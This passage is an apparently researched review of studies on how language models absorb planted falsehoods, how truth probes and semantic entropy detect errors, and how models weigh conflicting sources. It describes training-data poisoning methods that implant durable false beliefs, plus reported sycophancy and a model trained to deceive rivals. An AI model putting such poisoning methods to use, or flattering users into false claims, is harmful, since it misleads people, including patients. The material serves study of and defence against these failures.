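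A model could also answer direct questions correctly even though its decisions had changed. The smallest model, when trained on 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, still gave the true capital the higher probability in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct pick changed to the false capital. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about three boards. In the 15 cases, the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 units of log-probability per piece of text, so a small change in the question could reverse the order.

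Further training on the true statements corrected the models' answers but did not always correct their decisions. In one experiment, the corrected models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won 10.8% of the games, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from random picks. Models given the same corrective training but no false training won 88.4%. This result comes from three runs of one model, in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, corrected models won 82.7% of the games.

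One likely reason benchmarks miss this kind of damage is that almost none of their questions depend on the altered facts. Tian and Rizoiu tested a 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After training on the false documents, the model scored 0.31 points below the control, a difference small enough to be chance.

### The Australian bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about an emergency. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained one group of models on the misleading posts, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text. The passages made up 1.76% of the training text. They then gave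 the models 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests did not mention arson.

In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the misleading posts said that police had arrested people for arson. The false claim was most common in public briefings, appearing in seven of nine. Models trained on the corrected posts made the claim in 3 of 36 answers, and models trained on neutral text in 1 of 36. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. A search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

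To find out whether the number or the wording in the posts was responsible, the researchers varied each separately in new passages. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct figure of 24. Passages that gave the figure of 183 but described the legal action correctly led to no such claims. A medical equivalent would be a page that gives the correct dose of a drug but misstates what the drug treats, an error that someone checking only the numbers would miss.

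The researchers also asked each model how many people police had charged, and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100, as a decision-maker with a fixed threshold might. Late in training the models rarely answered 183, but 86 of 96 threshold decisions were still wrong. The false posts explain only part of these errors, because models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong, often by answering 133. After training on the corrected posts, models got 48 wrong. The study covers one false story and a few dozen answers per condition, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

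### How firmly models hold planted claims

In the capitals experiment, the planted falsehoods showed up in most direct answers but had a limited effect on the game. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found much deeper effects with a different kind of training text. For each false claim, they used 40,000 varied documents, such as imitation news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all consistent with the same detailed story. They continued training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Their 24 false claims ranged from invented political and sporting events to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square).

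The researchers measured what they call belief depth, meaning how closely a planted claim behaves like the model's ordinary knowledge. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking for the temperature, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the more plausible false claims consistently used them in such tasks.

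The model also kept to the false claims under most challenges. The researchers told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles, but this only slightly reduced its use of the claims. When a second model argued against a claim over four turns of conversation, the trained model usually still maintained it. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, longer reasoning made no consistent difference. When the researchers put a false claim only in the model's instructions, without any training, the model often abandoned it under pressure.

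Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to critique a text containing it. The probability that the original model gave each false claim before this training predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold. Existing knowledge therefore offers the least protection against plausible errors. That is a concern for medicine, where a daily dose of a weekly drug or a limit of 6,000 mg instead of 4,000 mg does not look absurd. For an invented disease such as bixonimania, there are no true documents to counter the false ones.

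Variety in the documents seems to explain much of the difference from the capitals experiment. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of a single text, the model did about as well on direct questions about the false claim but was much less likely to apply it in related tasks. Tian and Rizoiu's repeated statements about capitals resemble the paraphrases. A real misconception that spreads through news stories, forum posts and advice columns is closer to the varied documents, so it may affect decisions more than the capitals experiment suggests.

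### Whether training teaches models which sources to trust

A model could resist a widely repeated falsehood if it learned during training to give more weight to reliable sources. Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggested how in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). To predict text well, a model has to learn how different sources write and what they tend to claim. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for instance, consistently describes COVID vaccines as safe. If truthful sources in different fields have features in common, the model might group them into a single "truthful persona" and then produce accurate text even on subjects where the training data contains both true and false claims. This depends on the model linking reliable sources across fields, since no single source covers everything.

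*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested a simpler version of this with artificial source labels. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. The training text also included definitions of who each alias stood for, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the other never did. The model was then trained on new definitions with both tags, but without questions and answers to confirm or contradict them. It later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

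So ordinary training can teach a model to learn more from a source that has been right before. The difference was small, though, and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. When the researchers directly asked the models whom an alias referred to, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. They expect the advantage of reliable sources to grow with larger models and datasets, in which a website's name could serve as the tag. But websites are rarely as consistent as the tags in the experiment, and the difference shrank when the researchers made the tags less consistent.

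A model might also rely on style. Krestnikov cites *Formality Is Favored*, a 2024 experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues in which models trained on conflicting information tended to follow the more formal and better-presented text. Formal writing may be a useful sign of reliability on the open web, where many careful sources use it, but anyone can imitate it.

More recent experiments with larger models found little sensitivity to sources. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and the choice made no clear difference to how well training instilled the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect of training somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Because all the documents in each set supported the same claim, the experiment did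 not test what happens when a respected institution and an obscure website contradict each other in the same training text.

*Negation Neglect*, a 2026 paper, describes models that learned false claims from documents that repeatedly warned the claims were untrue. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In tests with Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, the average rate of answers that treated such claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Models also learned the claims when the documents presented them as fiction or as coming from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website, according to the news article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. When the documents also supplied the true fact, such as the name of the actual winner, the rate was lower but still 39.9%.

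This could matter for medicine because much accurate health writing repeats a myth to refute it. A page warning that 6,000 mg of acetaminophen is not safe might strengthen a model's link between the drug and that dose. The experiments trained models heavily on a few invented claims, so a handful of such pages among millions may have no such effect, especially if others state the correct limit. Models did recognise the claims as false when given the same documents along with the question, so a warning that fails during training may still work when a model reads the page while answering.

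## Measurements of truth and confidence inside the model

The training experiments judged models by their output. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for signs of whether a statement is true. If true and false statements produce different patterns of activations, software might use those patterns to flag an incorrect dose, even when the model states it fluently.

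### Fitting a probe to true and false sentences

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, start with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and similar ones that name the wrong country. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer (a stage of the computation) when the model reaches the closing full stop and has processed the whole sentence. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement. They subtract the average from each list and then search for 4,096 weights, *w*, that make

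probability of "true" = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*w*·*h*))

high for true statements and low for false ones. Here *h* is the statement's list of numbers, and *w*·*h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The weights define what researchers call a truth direction.

The direction passes the test if it also works on statements that were not used to fit it, preferably statements about other subjects. A common score, the AUROC, is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher value than a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

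Burns and colleagues (2023) found such a direction without labels by pairing statements with their opposites and looking for a direction that separates the two. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used labelled statements and an even simpler probe, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. In the larger LLaMA 2 models, probes fitted to number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Adding the truth direction from statements about cities to the activations for false vocabulary statements moved a 13-billion-parameter model 85% of the way towards treating them as true.

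Researchers also checked whether the truth probes were only detecting likely text. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some statements of this kind, so the models' activations contained information about truth beyond how likely the text was.

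*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests that predicting text produces a truth direction because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the rest of the document slightly better.

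### Negated statements, new subjects and invented drugs

Later work found that truth directions carry over less widely than the early results suggested. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe to plain statements about cities. In the early layers of the Llama model, it scored close to 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. Statements that required counting were harder. A probe fitted to counts over two cities scored only 0.57 on counts over five, while one fitted to the five-city statements reached 0.82. Probes for sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. A model would need this kind of arithmetic to judge whether a patient's tablets and cold remedy together exceed a daily limit.

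*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. Results in *Represented but misread* (2026) fit that idea. In two models without post-training, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the general truth direction reflected whether a city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". Other probes still separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly, but the models' answers made little use of this information. OLMo 2 judged the negated statements poorly, and Apertus tended to label true ones false and false ones true. The versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 without post-training judged them perfectly.

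Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But probes fitted to these kinds of truth failed on sycophancy, scoring about 0.55 when a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A monitor using these probes could easily miss a model agreeing that 6,000 mg is fine. A probe fitted to all the kinds, including sycophancy, did well on each of them. Developers can therefore cover a known type of falsehood by adding examples of it to the probe's training data, but a new type may still go undetected.

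Medicine also has many claims that a model has no basis for judging. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models on statements about cities, word meanings and what drugs treat. Some of the drugs and diseases were invented, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Standard probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false. A probe with a third category, "neither", performed better and transferred better to other subjects. Contested claims, such as those about acetaminophen in pregnancy, might also belong in a third category, but this study represented missing knowledge only with invented names, and Marks and Tegmark deliberately excluded controversial statements.

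### True, commonly asserted or expected

"Paris is in France" is true, many documents assert it, and a user would expect a helpful assistant to output it. A probe fitted to such sentences could be detecting any of these properties. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the statements they used cannot separate truth from common belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes may capture a model's judgement, which can differ from the facts. If so, a probe would classify a falsehood the model had learned as true.

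To find out whether a probe detects truth or popularity, researchers could train it on widely repeated truths and rarely stated falsehoods, then test it on rarely stated truths and widely repeated falsehoods. It would score the rare truths higher if it detects truth, and the common falsehoods higher if it detects popularity. Medical guidelines could supply the statements, because an old recommendation may appear in far more documents than its replacement. If the model's training text is public, researchers could count how often each claim occurs in it.

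Slocum and colleagues came close to this test when they planted false claims in a model by further training, which changed how often the model had seen a claim but not whether it was true. Truth probes mostly classified the planted answers to multiple-choice questions as true. But the probes may have been unreliable on this format, because they also tended to favour the false answers before the further training.

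Several experiments have separated the true answer from the answer a model is expected to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true and expected answers are always the same. A probe fitted only to ally cases scored 0.006 on a model that had learned to deceive every rival, which could suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth. A probe fitted to both ally and rival cases scored 1.000 on the same activations. However, the secret was written in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a copy of it rather than a judgement about truth.

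Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements became the expected ones. On their measure, a probe that followed expectation would score near 1 and one that followed literal truth would score near 0. Their probes scored about 0.55, which matches neither.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. They then used probes to score false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In Llama 3.3, these statements scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted then and are still true. The role-play training had raised the false statements' score by only 0.05, although the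 model stayed in character almost every time, so the probe was not simply detecting what the model was about to output. Old books assert many of these false beliefs, so popularity may still explain part of the 0.43, and the researchers caution that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

### Measuring confidence by asking again

Probes need activations, which users of most commercial models cannot see. Confidence is easier to measure. The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, and another is to multiply the probabilities it gave to each piece of its answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes both measures as often poorly calibrated. The second measure also depends on wording. A model might divide its probability among "4,000 mg", "4 grams" and "eight 500 mg tablets", so each answer gets a low score even though all three mean the same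 thing.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced to detect some hallucinations, measures uncertainty about meaning instead. The software samples several answers to one question. A language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if a share *p* of the answers falls in a group, the entropy is

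*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

with the sum taken over all the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) divides this by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of samples, to get a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model answers the question about acetaminophen ten times. Six answers mean 4,000 mg, three mean 3,000 mg and one means 6,000 mg. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. The table compares this with other possible results.

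| Meaning of the ten answers | Semantic entropy | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 mg | 0 | 0 |
| Six 4,000 mg, three 3,000 mg, one 6,000 mg | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Ten different doses | 2.30 | 1 |
| All 6,000 mg | 0 | 0 |

The measure gives the same score to ten correct answers and ten identical wrong ones. It can also flag answers when the model has invented nothing, as in the second row, where most of the spread comes from two limits that reputable sources give.

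A learned falsehood can easily produce the result in the last row. If 95 of 100 documents give the same wrong dose and the other five give the right one, a model that matches those frequencies will repeat the wrong dose in all ten samples about 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, this rises to 97%. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect only "confabulations", errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong, and not learned errors like this one.

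More capable models do not solve the problem either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, but errors a model repeats every time stay as common or become more common. All four types of detection method it tested struggled with the repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's activations helped, because different models often repeat different errors. This may help less with popular misconceptions, which both models could have learned from the same web pages.

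### Neighbourhood consistency

A model that answers a question correctly every time may still be easy to mislead. In a January 2026 study, Xu and colleagues selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

They proposed testing each fact together with related facts. If the question is who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the related questions might concern the rest of that mathematician's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours:

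score = *p*(main) × [*p*(1) × *p*(2) × … × *p*(*m*)]^(1/*m*)

A model that always answers the main question correctly, and answers four neighbouring questions correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, scores 0.77. It would score a perfect 1 if it were asked only the main question.

The researchers built 2,000 questions on science, culture, society and sport, with about eight neighbours each. For each of four models, they took the questions it answered correctly every time and compared the 35% with the highest neighbourhood scores to the 35% with the lowest. When they added a single piece of misleading context from simulated peers, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 82.4% in the high-scoring group and 70.8% in the low-scoring group. The gap was about 10 to 12 percentage points in every model, and it did not consistently shrink in larger Qwen2.5 models. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually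 helped, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes hurt.

Neighbourhood consistency therefore helps somewhat to predict whether a model will keep its answer after reading contrary text, although high-scoring answers were still far from secure. It cannot be used to check answers in actual use, because calculating the score requires knowing the correct answers in advance. A version that measured only whether a model's answers agreed with one another could give a high score to a false claim from a detailed, consistent story. The study also left out facts that change over time, which excludes much of medicine.

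### Possible uses in medical systems

A hospital could use semantic entropy to decide which answers to withhold or send to a pharmacist. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes this use, noting that the method needs no retraining and beat word-level confidence measures on general questions. Sampling ten answers multiplies the computation required, but *SEReDeEP* (2025) reports that a probe can estimate the entropy from activations with about a hundredth of the computation and some loss of accuracy. Before deployment, a developer could also use neighbourhood scores to find drug facts that a model answers correctly but holds weakly.

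The medical tests so far mostly use isolated statements and benchmark questions. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on statements about drugs, cities and word meanings. They put 100 statements about invented things before each true statement, then asked the model whether the true statement was true. Models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted without the added text. Familiar fiction generally had a weaker effect.

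For *MedHallu* (2025), researchers generated 50 false answers to each medical question and grouped them by meaning. The groups that language models reliably failed to detect as false were closer in meaning to the correct answer. This is a problem for medical safeguards because a correct drug name with a wrong dosing interval is close to the truth and can still kill. Probes may also work less well in long consultations. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that they worked well on short conversations ending in a falsehood, but very poorly on longer ones where the falsehood came earlier. None of these studies measured whether a warning from a probe or an entropy score changed what a clinician or patient did.

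## Experiments on how models weigh conflicting sources

When a search returns pages that give different daily limits for acetaminophen, the figure the user gets depends on how strongly each page shifts the model's probabilities. Researchers can measure a text's influence by controlling what it claims and who appears to have written it.

In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 real questions, with an average of about ten web passages each, and found explicit contradictions in 57.2% of cases. That share may be higher than for the questions people usually ask, because the benchmark is about conflict. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had considerable trouble organising and explaining the contradictory answers.

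### How the experiments create a conflict

In the simplest design, researchers ask a model a question, record the answer it gives from stored knowledge, and ask again after showing it a document that contradicts that answer. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, tested models this way and varied how far the document's claim was from the truth. A model does well if it keeps its correct answers and gives up its wrong ones. But Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test* that assistants usually search because the model may not know the answer. Stored knowledge then offers little protection against a false document.

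Researchers can keep a model's stored knowledge from affecting the test by giving it two contradictory documents about something they invented. Neither answer is true outside the documents, so any consistent preference must come from features of the documents, such as the named source, the style or their order.

Real conversations also include a user, who may be wrong. For example, a user might write that a friend safely takes 6,000 mg a day, while a fetched page gives a limit of 4,000 mg. Experiments that combine the model's stored knowledge, a document and a user's claim can show which has the most influence on the answer.

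### Choosing between two documents

For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) built 7,440 pairs of short tables about invented people, buildings, products and other things. The two tables in a pair differed in only one fact, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers also invented the sources: newspapers and government agencies named after fictional places, private individuals, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. They asked each of 13 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to choose between the two facts, labelled A and B.

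The researchers recorded the probability of answer A without any sources, then added the sources and measured the change:

source preference = *P*(A with sources) − *P*(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives fact A a probability of 55% over conflicting fact B when no sources are named. If this rises to 75% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the original 55% removes any tendency to favour one fact regardless of source. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever option comes first or last.

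All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one without. When both facts had sources, 11 of the 13 favoured government and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

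Such a ranking is a rough guide at best. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A pharmacist's social media post about a drug interaction may also be better informed than a newspaper article.

Nothing in the documents could settle the question, but most models chose an answer even when they could decline. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%. Only two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, gave it more than 50% in any condition.

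### Repetition can outweigh the source

When Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from different social media users, every model switched from favouring the government version to favouring the social media one. The average shift was 33.9 percentage points. Agreement between two users is some evidence if they are independent, so the researchers tested agreement and repetition separately. When a single table named both users as its sources, the preference shifted by only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government. When one user's table appeared twice, the preference shifted by 30.0 points and every model favoured the repeated version.

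This is nearly the opposite of how the evidence should count, because copies of one post should count as only one source. People have a similar bias, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate if they have seen it before. An assistant that searches the web could favor a wrong dose on several pages that copied one another over the correct dose on an official page.

Telling models to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then retrained a copy of the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They showed the copy examples in which one table appeared twice, and penalised it when its probabilities differed from those the original model gave without the repetition. A second, smaller penalty kept the copy close to the original on ordinary examples.

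In the final version of the paper, Schuster and colleagues report that this method reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. It also worked on types of source that the retraining had not included. But the figures come from one small model answering the same kind of artificial question, with an added instruction to consider credibility. Software that deleted duplicate tables would also have worked here, as the researchers acknowledge, though deleting duplicates would be harder on the real web.

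### Revising an answer after reading a claim

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with known numerical answers, such as a past survey result or a country's ratio of pupils to teachers. They then told each model that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites were real and varied in popularity and reliability. The researchers measured reliability with a score that combines several existing ratings of news sites. They ran almost 670,000 trials.

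An invented trial shows how the scoring works. Suppose 40% of Americans gave a certain answer in a survey, and the model first answers 30%. The researchers tell it that a site with a reliability of 0.9 gave the figure as 20%, and the model changes its answer to 24%. Then:

update = |30 − 24| = 6

improvement = |30 − 40| − |20 − 40| = −10

The improvement is negative because the site's claim is further from the truth than the model's first answer, so ideally the model would have changed its answer very little. If a site with a reliability of 0.3 had made the same claim and the model had changed its answer by only 2 points, it would at least have given more weight to the more reliable site.

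Ashkinaze and colleagues measure source discernment as the rank correlation between the update and the site's reliability across many trials. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the update and the improvement. A score of 1 means the model always updates more for more reliable sites or more helpful claims, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. The researchers also surveyed 299 American chatbot users, most of whom agreed that models should have both kinds of discernment. The table shows results for five of the models, and how often each one kept a correct first answer when it read a false claim.

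| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Source discernment was close to zero in every model. Between trials that differed in the site's reliability, the more reliable site produced the larger update only 51% or 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03, but even a rank correlation of 0.07 accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in how the updates rank. Newer and larger models were generally better at keeping correct answers and at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, but not at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

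The design may explain part of the low scores. A model that already has the right answer should not change it for any site, and a claim that is three times too large may be implausible whichever site makes it. Such trials pull the correlation towards zero even if the model judges sources well. Models with a wrong first answer moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (in 22.1% of all trials, against 21.3%). The mix of claims affects this result, because four of the five multipliers produced false claims, probably a much higher share than an ordinary search would return.

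Simple instructions helped somewhat. When models had to rate a site's reliability before revising their answer, source discernment rose to 0.09. Their ratings correlated moderately with the reference scores (0.41), and their updates correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so the models misjudged some sites and did not fully act on their own ratings. Asking a model to check whether its first answer was correct helped it keep correct answers, and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth. Telling models to treat the task as a probability problem, with larger changes for more reliable sites, raised source discernment but also led them to abandon more correct answers.

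### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Schuster and colleagues found a consistent ranking of sources, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues found that reliability hardly mattered. One reason is that the first study compared kinds of sources and the second compared individual news sites. A name like "Civil Registry" shows what kind of source it is, even if the town is fictional. But a real news site's name shows little about its record, so a model can use that record only if it learned about it in training. All 132 sites would also count as newspapers in Schuster and colleagues' ranking, so a model could consistently favour a government agency over a stranger without distinguishing reliable newspapers from unreliable ones.

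The tasks also differed. In the forced-choice study, the models had no stored knowledge of the subject, and the researchers measured probabilities, so they could detect a shift from 55% to 60%. In the other study, a model could keep its own answer, and a small shift in probability might not have changed the number it gave.

Another possible explanation is that a model treats "this site said" as hearsay from the user and discounts it for every site. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models themselves had found the claim in a web search. Source discernment stayed near zero. The models did not actually run a search, so the test did not cover errors in finding or citing documents.

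Models may do better if the prompt contains a source's track record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a log of 20 weekly river forecasts by two fictional villagers. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models rated new forecasts 15.5 to 41.1 points more likely to be true when they came from the more accurate villager. Five of the six models also gave more credit to that villager's explanations of other local events, such as the claim that a fever came from goat pens. They gave almost no extra credit when the explanation involved spirits.

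A search system could therefore supply reliability information with each page, although real records are rarely as clear as a log of 20 forecasts. Vocabulary may also distort how a model judges a source. In a separate experiment, Guan found that the models mostly rated meaningless statements in New Age wording as more credible from a spiritual leader, and those in physics wording as more credible from a scientist. People in the original study of the New Age statements found the scientist more credible. Guan's experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it shows that wording can change which source a model favours, but not how often this happens.

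### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Models choose the better of two sources more easily than they reject a bad source when it is the only one. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested both, using documents that GPT-4o had written about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. The documents imitated sources from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* to Reddit, fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy texts, and each carried a matching web address. The researchers instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

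In the first task, a model read one unreliable document, along with irrelevant ones, and was asked a question that only the unreliable document addressed. The correct response was to abstain. In the second, it answered a question on which a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures. In the third, it wrote a factual summary from two such documents, and another model checked whether the unreliable one had influenced the text. The table shows the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was from *Britannica*.

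| Model | Fan fiction alone | Question with both | Summary with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The last three models write out their reasoning before they answer, which probably explains why they did much better than GPT-4o on contradictory documents. But o3 almost always repeated a figure from fan fiction when no other figure was available. Many medical searches may resemble that task, because the only page that gives a specific answer about a rare condition or an obscure drug interaction may be unreliable.

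All the models could identify the better sources when the researchers asked them directly, so a failure to recognise bad sources cannot explain most of the errors. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, then drafted a sentence that hinted at a grant programme mentioned only in the fan fiction. Its final summary named the programme.

The same pattern appeared in 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and the other from an unreliable site. The researchers had inserted contradictory details into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer or none in 28.8% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 24.0%, mostly by answering "I don't know", even when it described the Reuters article as more trustworthy. In medicine, answering "I don't know" would sometimes be safer than giving a wrong answer.

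### Claims from users and from documents

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) extended the ClashEval approach to include claims made by the user. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each question appeared in 13 versions: one with no outside claim, four with a correct or incorrect claim from either the user or a document, and eight with claims from both, in either order.

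A statistical model estimated how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, a correct claim from a document multiplied the odds by 10.5, and one from the user by 7.9. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training seems to be part of the reason. Llama models gave more weight to the user before post-training, with an average ratio of user to document influence of 1.19, and more weight to documents afterwards, with a ratio of 0.85. The difference between user and document influence nearly disappeared when the claims were worded more naturally to fit the question.

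Documents and users could both easily mislead the models. In one set of results, models with a wrong first answer adopted a correct claim about 90% of the time when it came from a document and 87% when it came from the user. Models with a correct first answer kept it only 31% of the time when a document contradicted it and 41% when the user did. A preference for documents therefore protects against mistaken users but makes a bad document more damaging. Li and colleagues classify most of the models as "impressionable", meaning they accept outside claims whether or not they are correct.

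Further training made models more resistant to wrong claims but also less likely to accept corrections. After researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on a mixture of correct, incorrect and conflicting claims, its accuracy when it read wrong claims rose from 10.7% to 51.7%, and the share of correct answers it kept rose from 18% to 67%. But the share of its wrong answers that it corrected after reading a correct claim fell from 92% to 65%. For a hospital system that retrieves current guidelines, that loss could matter more than the gain, because the model's stored knowledge may be out of date. In another test, the researchers instructed a version of the same model that reasons before answering to rely only on its own knowledge. The share of correct answers it kept rose from 45% to 57%, and it did not become less likely to accept correct claims.

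### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

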